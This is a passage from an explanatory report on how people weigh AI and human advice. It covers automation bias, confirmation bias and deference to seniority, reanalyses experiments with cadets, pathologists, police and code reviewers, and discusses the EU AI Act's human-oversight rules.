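The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Everyone played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of all rounds, so we would expect roughly 520 and 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice. The totals therefore appear to include all such rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. People could not follow wrong advice when the advice was right, so these percentages understate how often they followed wrong advice when they got it.

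The public followed wrong advice 143 times and the cadets 20 times. If about half of the trials had wrong advice, those counts are about 18% and 8% of such trials. The regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, gives similar rates, 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, because it used only trials with wrong advice.

The aversion figures look odd when the same arithmetic is applied to them. They would mean that people in both groups rejected the advice in about 90% of the trials where it was right.

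The likely reason is that Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. A participant who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept it seems to count as having rejected the advice. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. They acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust. A proper measure of aversion would use only trials in which the AI was right and the first answer was wrong.

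The evidence for a difference in automation bias is stronger, because a person can make this error only by switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Cadets probably had more chances to make it, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. If first answers in the experiment were as accurate as those in practice, the public changed about 35% of their right answers to wrong ones, and the cadets about 10%.

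Low skill may be one reason for the difference, because 52% is barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice. But the difference remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not be the whole explanation. Both groups also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, which suggests that much of the switching had little to do with whether the advice came from a machine.

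The cadets' response to descriptions of the adviser is better evidence of their good judgement. They switched nearly twice as often when they read that it had undergone extensive testing as when they read that it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

The two samples were also tested three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI. This is true of the first answer, but how people decide whether to follow an AI could well have changed in those years. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, whereas the cadets were 72% male and all attended the same American academy. The cadets' training may explain the difference in results, but the experiment cannot separate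 its effect from those of the other differences between the samples.

### Why the rates differ so much

Three further experiments produced very different figures. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level a common DNA test requires. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people job applicants' CVs with recommendations that sometimes favoured one racial group.

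| Experiment | Headline figure | What it measures | When people saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 3.9% and 9.0% | Switches to a wrong answer, out of all easier trials with AI advice | After answering |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | Right answers that became wrong, out of all estimates with AI | After answering, in an earlier session |
| Beck and colleagues | 18% to 69% | Wrong suggestions that people accepted, by type of error | Before answering |
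| Wilson and colleagues | Up to 90% | Choices that favoured the group the AI favoured | Before answering |
| Goulas and colleagues | 22% | Extra grading error under an AI label | Before answering |

The pathologists' 7% is 38 out of all 560 estimates. The error was possible only when the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher. On the other hand, nobody repeated the task without the AI. People's estimates of the same image vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 might have crossed the 25% line anyway.

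The pathologists moved to the AI's side of the line 67 times. Of those moves, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it made the estimates more accurate overall, reducing their average distance from the true percentage from about 14 points to 12.

People also catch far more errors in the advice when they can check it easily. In the emissions task, they caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, which they could find by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. But everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so it doesn't show how many people would have made the same mistakes without one. Some people who missed the difficult errors may not have understood the rules.

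In the hiring experiment, participants had no correct answer against which to check the AI's advice. Each set of five applicants contained two white and two non-white men with equally good CVs, plus one who was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three, so choosing only qualified applicants meant favouring one group. Without recommendations, 49% of choices for high-status jobs favoured white applicants, according to the researchers' statistical model. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants.

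No single choice in that experiment was a mistake, because any of the four qualified applicants would have been acceptable. Following a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. The harm appears only over many decisions, when every tie goes to the same group. The 90% figure therefore measures how strongly advice can steer people who have no reason to choose otherwise, not how often they accept errors they could have caught. The recommendations still influenced some people who called them poor.

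People seem to resist advice better once they have committed to an answer. The cadets and pathologists, whose rates are the lowest, answered before they saw the AI's advice. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to prove anything, but Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on judging a defendant's guilt in which people who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. However, people who answer first may cling to a mistake that the machine could have corrected.

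Under the time pressure of a ten-second countdown, the pathologists replaced right answers with wrong ones as often as they did without it, 19 times in each condition. But the wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The number of cases is small, although the pathologists also generally moved closer to the AI's estimates when time was short.

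High stakes might make people more careful, but the five experiments barely test this, because none of them put a real patient, pupil or applicant at risk. The cadets earned a trivial amount of course credit, and the teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance of a £0.75 bonus for accuracy, which made no difference. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk is not an important cause of automation bias, but they base this on very few studies.

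Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex in the emissions task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so scepticism was bound to improve accuracy. With a program that is right 95% of the time, the same attitude might reduce it.

### Whether explanations help

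Romeo and Conti found that explanations of a machine's advice, which are meant to help people see when it is wrong, often fail to reduce automation bias and sometimes make it worse. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which highlight the areas that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

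Changing the explanation did not reliably help. Complicated explanations overloaded people in one experiment, and very simple ones were especially misleading in another. A third team tested several formats with 41 medical professionals checking chemotherapy prescriptions. None of the formats significantly improved their ability to spot wrong recommendations.

Explanations may nevertheless improve decisions on average. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the average gain would be about 3.4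 points. Whether that gain justifies making people worse at catching the AI's errors depends on how much harm those errors do.

Explanations seem most likely to reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check. Romeo and Conti cite experiments with 731 people solving mazes, which suggest that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. Someone can trace a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. The hospital committee can't test a sentence saying that the fast-track lane scored well because it "reduces queues", but it could check the patient numbers and the calculation behind the score.

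Another approach is to make people think before they accept the advice, for example by having them answer first or wait for the AI's suggestion. In an experiment with 199 people, such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked these measures less because they took more effort. An organisation that chooses software based on users' preferences may therefore choose the version that is least effective at protecting them from wrong advice.

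In their review, Romeo and Conti searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so they were less likely to find studies of people who rely on machines too little. They summarised the experiments without combining their results into an average effect. Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias and pointed to selective adherence instead.

### When procedures require over-reliance

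An operator may follow wrong advice without being biased. Kahn and colleagues note that military procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The cause would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and training operators to be more sceptical would not remove it.

Targets can have the same effect. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 of every 100 recommendations, and managers, worried about inconsistency, tell staff to override no more than 5. Staff who recognise every error must still follow at least 5 of the 10 wrong recommendations. An outside researcher who counted only the decisions would report severe automation bias, even though the staff had made no mistakes of their own.

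Time limits have a similar effect. If the hospital committee has two hours for 12 proposals, and checking the program's figures takes 30 minutes per proposal, it can check at most four. At least eight scores will go unchecked, however sceptical the members are.

Researchers can separate the two causes by changing the rule while keeping the people and the machine the same. Beck and colleagues did this on a small scale. They randomly assigned half of their participants to supply the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Participants who had to supply the number rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones.

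However, their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Making overrides more laborious discourages both good and bad ones, so the result depends on which kind is more common. A hospital that requires a written reason for every override should therefore check how overridden cases turned out before deciding whether the rule helps.

Telling staff that they are responsible for the outcome is unlikely to make up for a bad procedure. Romeo and Conti describe a personnel-selection experiment with 93 people in which emphasising responsibility did not significantly increase how thoroughly participants checked the AI's recommendations. Telling participants that the system could make errors did make them check more thoroughly, but this would not help a committee that has no time to check.

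### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, mentions automation bias by name. Providers must design and supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of this bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, especially when the system recommends decisions for people to make.

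These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems in the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III. The duty of human oversight itself did not change. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is August 2028. The law is also expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments as mostly cosmetic and says they only bought time.

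The listed areas include recruitment and student assessment, so programs like those in the hiring and grading experiments could fall under Article 14. Military systems are outside the Act, and a program that scores a hospital's reform proposals probably does not count as high-risk.

The article's main weakness is that it treats automation bias chiefly as something overseers should be aware of. Awareness may lead them to check more, but it cannot give them time to check or lift a limit on overrides. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. If "support" includes enough time to check, this requirement could reduce over-reliance more than a warning about bias would. Neither article specifically addresses the opposite error of ignoring a machine that is right.

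## Favouring the option one already prefers

A slight preference formed early in a decision changes how people interpret later evidence, whether it comes from a colleague, a report or a program. A director who follows a program only when it recommends the fast-track lane might well treat a colleague's advice the same way.

### How an early leaning grows

Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, gave people fairly balanced information about two made-up brands, one feature at a time. Once a brand moved ahead, people judged the next feature to favour that brand more than it did. This happened even though they had no favourite at the start, and even when nobody asked them to choose. The distortion was about twice as large as the better-known tendency to justify a choice after making it. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information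 during decisions*, had already found the same distortion in people who were given a reason to prefer one option from the start.

Researchers measure distortion by asking people, after each piece of information, how strongly it favours either option and which option is now ahead. They compare the answers with those of people who have no favourite. The questions themselves might create a preference, but in an experiment with 223 participants reported in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, removing them did not significantly change people's final choices.

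A small bias in weighing evidence can determine which proposal a committee favours. Suppose the hospital committee reads six equally strong reports, three for each proposal. Each report should double the odds in favour of the proposal it supports, so together they should leave the odds at 1:1. But suppose members change the odds by a factor of only 1.5 when a report goes against the proposal that is ahead. If the reports alternate, starting with one for the lane, the odds in its favour go from 2:1 to 1.33:1, then 2.67:1, 1.78:1, 3.56:1 and finally 2.37:1, or about 70%. If they alternated starting with one for the discharge team, the same six reports would leave the committee about 70% confident in the discharge team.

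Whoever speaks first may have an advantage. Russo and Chaxel (2010), in *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness*, showed people television commercials either before or after factual information about the products. When a commercial came first, people began by preferring its product and then interpreted the facts in its favour. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, extended this research to people judging a single option, as a committee does when it has only one proposal.

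Collecting balanced evidence does not prevent distortion. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies in which consumers did not look for information supporting their preferred product before choosing, although people do so afterwards. Keeping all the evidence in view may not help either. In another of the sensitivity experiments, with 214 people, distortion increased when earlier information stayed available, apparently because seeing it again strengthened people's preferences.

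People may also check unwelcome evidence more carefully. Suppose a committee has ten reports that favour the lane and ten that oppose it, and two in each group have reached the wrong conclusion. If a director who favours the lane checks only the opposing reports and correctly reverses the two mistaken ones, the count becomes 12 to 8 in favour. Correcting the mistakes in both groups would have left it at 10 to 10.

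People can also give too little thought to advice they don't welcome. Health Education England, which trained staff for England's health service, warned clinicians not to accept an AI's information uncritically when it matches their intuition, and not to reject its recommendations without proper thought when they don't match.

As confidence in the favoured option grows, contrary advice has less effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from an AI's. The more confident they were at first, the less likely they were to adopt its answer (odds ratio 0.58), even after accounting for whether each answer was right. The analysis was small, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

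### Telling confirmation bias from similar tendencies

Distortion before a decision is a form of confirmation bias. It resembles three other tendencies, but experiments can separate them:

| Tendency | What produces it | How an experiment can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | An existing belief or preference | Give people different first impressions, then the same evidence |
| Motivated reasoning | A wish for one conclusion to be true | Reward people if one conclusion wins, but give everyone the same evidence |
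| Anchoring | The number or suggestion people see first | Change what people see first without changing what they prefer |
| Selective adherence | Advice that matches or contradicts a prior view | Change whether the advice matches that view without changing how accurate it is |

Motivated reasoning requires a stake in the answer, such as the extra staff a consultant would gain from a fast-track lane. Participants in the experiments with made-up brands had no such stake, but they still distorted the evidence. A stake can make the bias stronger, as can a firm commitment, ambiguous evidence or a source that seems credible.

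Anchoring can work against a preference. A director who hopes the lane will save 40 minutes may stay too close to the program's estimate of 10 because that number came first. A person's own first estimate can also be an anchor. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave their own first estimates slightly more weight than the AI's.

Selective adherence is a way people treat advice, and any of the other three tendencies could contribute to it. It can also be partly good reasoning even when it looks like a bias, because advice that agrees with a competent person is more likely to be right.

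### What agreement is worth

Suppose a person and a machine each judge 100 proposals as good or bad. The person is right in 70 cases and the machine in 80, and their errors are independent.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

They agree in 62 cases. Both are right in 56 of these, or 90%, and both are wrong in the other 6, where they agree because there are only two possible answers. They disagree in the remaining 38 cases, and the machine is right in 24 of those, or 63%.

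A person who starts out 70% confident should therefore be 90% confident when the machine agrees, and it makes sense to trust the machine's advice more in those cases. But this depends on the person's and the machine's errors being independent, since a machine that only repeats the person's opinion adds no evidence.

It is a mistake to ignore the machine whenever it disagrees. Someone who does so keeps every first answer and stays at 70 right, while someone who always follows the machine gets 80 right. Doing better than 80 requires recognising when contrary advice is right. For example, a person who followed 20 of the 24 right pieces of contrary advice and only 4 of the 14 wrong ones would get 70 + 20 − 4 = 86 right.

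Real decisions show a similar pattern. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The AI correctly contradicted people's first answers in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. People adopted the correct contrary advice only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answers 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the person in the example would get about 75 cases right (70 + 0.34 × 24 − 0.20 × 14), an improvement roughly half as large as they would get by always following the machine. Preference may not be the only reason, because people who overestimate their own accuracy would also keep their answers.

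If people have already made up their minds, accepting a machine's advice only when it agrees with them leads to the same decisions as ignoring it. Only their confidence and the reasons they give will differ, so this selective adherence is hard to detect from decisions alone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American college, with a sample of 19,545, that randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score admissions officers saw for each applicant. A more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances. The officers may have ignored the scores or used them only to support decisions they would have made anyway.

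### The Dutch experiments on stereotypes

A stereotype is also a prior view. In three experiments published in 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants made decisions about schoolteachers' employment, aided by a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

The first experiment, with 605 participants, tested automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. Participants saw a prediction from an algorithm or an expert, along with other information that gave them a reason to doubt it. Automation bias would lead them to follow the prediction more often when it came from the algorithm than when the same prediction came from the expert, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

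The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this test and also varied whether the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted the stereotype. This difference did not vary significantly between the algorithm and the expert, so the results give no reason to expect that replacing a human adviser with a program would remove the problem.

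The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants. Again there was no evidence of automation bias, but this time there was no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias.

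This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because the researchers had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may have been less inclined to follow stereotypes all along, or they may have recognised the purpose of the test. A shortage of participants is a less likely reason, since this was the largest of the three experiments. If the scandal was the cause, its effect may fade as people forget it.

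Research on courts has produced similar results. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants agreed more with an algorithm when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for black defendants or a low risk for white ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a sentencing study in which a defendant's race helped predict when decisions departed from algorithmic advice. Race could have been associated with other facts about the cases in the sentencing study, so its result is weaker evidence that stereotypes were the cause.

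### Police officers and psychologists

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how police officers respond to advice that fits their professional experience. The researchers gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios each (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and collected 294 responses. Officers saw a map with two places where they could try to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI recommended one. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place fitted professional judgement. After the robbery, for example, it was the one near the motorway, because cash-machine robbers usually escape in fast cars.

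Officers' trust in the recommendation averaged about 5.25 on a seven-point scale when it fitted professional judgement and 4.87 when it did not. Trust in contrary advice was therefore still above the midpoint of 4, so the researchers go too far in concluding that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%, so the gap of 0.38 points corresponds to only about 10% higher odds.

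The experiment also had no known right answer. Trusting advice more when it fits one's experience is reasonable if that experience is any good, as the 100-case example shows. Lowering one's trust in contrary advice by more than the evidence justifies would be an error, but the experiment did not measure how large a reduction was justified.

Some officers also saw an explanation, for instance that robbers often flee by motorway. Explanations raised average trust in contrary advice from 4.73 to 4.98 and left trust in matching advice almost unchanged, at 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. None of these effects was statistically significant. If the increase is real, it would close about half of the gap in trust between contrary and matching advice, so a larger experiment might find that explanations slightly raise trust in contrary advice.

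Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar pattern among mental health professionals and psychology students. Participants first diagnosed a patient described in a short text and then saw a mock AI's recommendation on triage (how urgently the patient needed care, and what kind). They trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to accept it when it matched their diagnosis.

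The acceptance rates are weak evidence of bias, since accepting advice that matches one's own diagnosis requires no change of mind. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of contrary advice, which could be justified if their expertise was real. If the person in the 100-case example were right in 90 cases instead of 70, they and the machine would disagree in 26 cases, and the machine would be right in only 8 of those. The person should then usually keep their own answer. But people who claim expertise may not be that accurate, so a hospital would need to check their track record.

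### Confidence after agreement and contradiction

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) directly measured changes in confidence in an experiment on self-diagnosis. Each of the 81 participants received eight descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then heard a recommendation that the researchers had written in advance. It matched their choice in half of the 648 trials and contradicted it in the rest. Participants could then change their answer.

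Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. This difference does not show confirmation bias, because people have no reason to change a diagnosis when the AI agrees with it. As the researchers acknowledge, people who simply deferred to the AI would produce the same difference.

The changes in confidence are better evidence. Average confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. The small fall is an average across two groups of trials. In the 176 trials where participants kept their diagnosis, confidence fell by 0.36. In the 148 where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

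In the 100-case example, confidence in the first answer should rise from 70% to 90% after agreement and fall from 70% to 37% after disagreement. But among participants who kept their answer, confidence rose more after agreement than it fell after disagreement. That fits confirmation bias, although these participants may also have had better reasons for their first choice than those who switched. The experiment did not score whether diagnoses were correct, so it cannot show how far their confidence should have moved.

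Participants took 6.0 seconds on average to decide when the recommendation contradicted them and 2.7 seconds when it agreed with them. They may have been checking unwelcome advice more closely, but anyone who takes a conflict seriously needs more time. Whether the recommendation came in a human-sounding or machine-like voice made no significant difference.

Agreement between a person and an AI is most dangerous when both are wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI reinforced pathologists' mistaken estimates by repeating them, an effect called false confirmation. Time pressure unexpectedly weakened this effect.

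### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

A common remedy is to have people write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. This prevents the machine's advice from becoming the option they favour from the start, but it also gives them an answer to defend.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to decide from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the wrong advice, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

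However, this compares people who had not yet seen the advice with people who had. Once the first group saw it and could revise their answers, the share who were right fell to 43.2%, against 34.2% for the group that had seen the advice first, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group fully accepted the AI's verdict, but many moved to "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

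Seeing the AI's advice first helped in the other two cases, where the AI was right. Of the people who saw the advice first, 63.2% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. In a second experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence, seeing wrong advice first again pulled judgements towards it. When the statements pointed to innocence, people put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average if they had seen the AI's advice, and at 18 if they had not.

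Experts can be very reluctant to change a judgement they have already recorded. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while eight recorded their own answers before seeing them. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

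The caution of the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results was useful when the AI was wrong. In those cases, on the findings where the correct answer was most certain, they were right 66% of the time, against 62% for those who saw its results from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Overall accuracy was 90% and 91%, a difference too small for the study to detect.

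Whether recording a judgement first helps therefore depends on how accurate the machine is. In the 100-case example, a procedure that makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow contrary advice, whether that advice is right or wrong, loses 2.4 right answers and prevents 1.4 wrong ones. The same procedure would help if the machine were right less often than the person.

A hospital can avoid this trade-off by asking someone else to settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who has no earlier answer to defend, judges the case without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the procedure using people's judgements from earlier experiments. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, with an overall gain of 4.45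 percentage points.

When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while people reconsidering their own answer switched to the AI's 34% of the time. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had given the right answer themselves. At these rates, about 80 of the 100 answers in the example would end up right. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it works badly when people do little better than chance at the task. A second assessor who already shares the director's enthusiasm for the fast-track lane would be less useful.

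### Considering the opposite

A different remedy is to make people consider how their preferred answer could be wrong. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 by giving people with strong views about capital punishment mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Participants showed less bias when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, but asking them to be fair and unbiased did little.

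The hospital committee could do the same with the program's score. If the program ranks the fast-track lane first, members can ask what they would have said about its data and method if it had ranked the discharge team first. Any objection they would have raised also applies to the actual ranking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) suggests that the wording of such questions matters. It compared prompts that made people question an AI's plan for a writing task. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions missed fewer errors than people who had to answer "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt, so the experiment does not show that either kind of question helps.

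*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that when the AI asked its users questions, they became more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. A remedy for selective adherence needs to do both, because general scepticism would also make people reject good advice. Feedback related to users' own confidence had little effect, perhaps because they found it hard to relate that confidence to the AI's accuracy.

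### Having to justify the decision

People may also reason more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify their decision. Someone who finds out after deciding can only look for reasons to support the choice. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability works best when people learn of it before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. A committee that answers to a director who openly favours the fast-track lane meets neither condition, and may only prepare arguments for the lane.

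In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat repeat their earlier experiment on stereotypes, but tell a random subset of participants beforehand that they will be accountable for their decisions. If accountability works, those participants should be less inclined to follow advice just because it fits a stereotype.

Accountability could also make people too harsh on a good machine. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that people who expect to be held accountable analyse information more critically and so pay more attention to an adviser's imperfections. Since people tend to penalise algorithms more than humans for mistakes, they may reject an algorithm that performs better than they do. The machine in the 100-case example is wrong 20 times,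 but a person who dismisses it for those errors goes back to being wrong 30 times.

Fear of blame could instead make people follow a machine they doubt. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public blames judges more or less depending on whether the judges agree with an algorithm. Two experiments on three representative American samples did not support the expected pattern of blame. Judges who override an algorithm may therefore have less to fear from the public than they think, though an employer could still penalise them. A hospital could reduce the pressure to follow a program by requiring the same written justification whether the committee follows the program or overrides it.

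## Deferring to seniority

Seniority can bias the hospital committee towards the fast-track lane in several ways. Members may rate the plan more highly because a consultant proposed it. They may keep quiet about its faults because the director has already praised it. Being senior may also affect which new ideas the director is willing to take up. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, hiding the consultant's name would not stop people from agreeing with a director whose preference they already know.

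### The same code under two job titles

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a label-swap test on 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. A header gave a fictional author's name and job title, either Level 1 Engineer or Principal Engineer, which is several grades higher. A sentence beside the code stated whether the author had used AI to help write it. The researchers randomly assigned the titles and AI statements.

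On a standardised scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation, the senior title raised the combined rating of the code's quality, readability and security by 0.148 and the rating of the author's competence by 0.178. If the hospital's ratings out of 100 have a standard deviation of 15 points, an increase of 0.148 is about 2 points, which would matter only when two proposals were close.

The AI statement had no detectable effect on the author's competence rating (estimate −0.034, confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061). The interval excludes a penalty as large as the one an earlier study found at a Chinese technology company, which came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code, so they had little reason to think less of a colleague who did the same.

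The job title did not change the number of comments reviewers left or how likely they were to recommend the author for a job. Reviewers seem to have raised about as many objections under either title but given the senior author a slightly better mark. They may still have overlooked more faults in the senior author's code. The researchers planted bugs in three of the four pieces, but they measured the number of comments, not how many of the bugs reviewers found.

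After each review, participants had to state the author's level, and only 48.1% of the answers matched the title on the page. Butler and colleagues think that many people gave the level they thought the code deserved, and the answers tracked the ratings of the code's quality. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it directed them to the note describing the change, while the title was in the header. But some reviewers may have missed the title. If half the reviewers did, the effect on the others would be about twice as large, or roughly 0.3. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis, which makes chance findings more likely.

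Senior engineers have a larger advantage in real reviews than in the Microsoft experiment. In an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, which Butler and colleagues cite, their odds of meeting strong pushback were about 62% lower than those of junior engineers. That converts to a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. The experiment's 0.178 is a third of that gap. The other two thirds could come from better code or different tasks, in which case rank carries some real information as well as an unearned bonus. The comparison is rough because it sets ratings of invented authors beside objections to real work. Using the code's 0.148 instead of 0.178 would make the experiment's share 28%.

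### How rank affects the rating of details

Sociologists explain such results with status characteristics theory, which Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch set out in 1972. According to this theory, people expect someone with a generally valued attribute, such as high rank, to be better at a task even when the attribute is irrelevant to it. For instance, a committee member might expect the consultant to understand hospital transport because consultants have high status.

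The halo effect is the tendency for a good overall impression to raise ratings of particular qualities. It helps explain why the senior title at Microsoft improved even the ratings of readability, which reviewers could judge for themselves by looking at the code.

People rely on status most when they know little else about each other. Butler and colleagues cite research in which members of work groups used tenure and certification as signs of expertise when they had little direct knowledge of their teammates. The Microsoft reviewers knew only each author's name, picture and title. A committee that has watched the bed manager solve problems for years may therefore pay less attention to the job title than those reviewers did. Butler and colleagues also cite an experiment with university students in which the author's seniority did not affect ratings of code quality. Students have spent less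 time than professional engineers in organisations where rank matters, although the two groups differ in other ways too.

### One paper by a laureate and a novice

A famous name can have a much larger effect than a job title. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent a real finance paper to reviewers for a journal. Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who worked at the same institute, had written it. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Reviewers agreed to read the paper without knowing who had written it. They then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody, and 313 sent in a report.

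| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Novice | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

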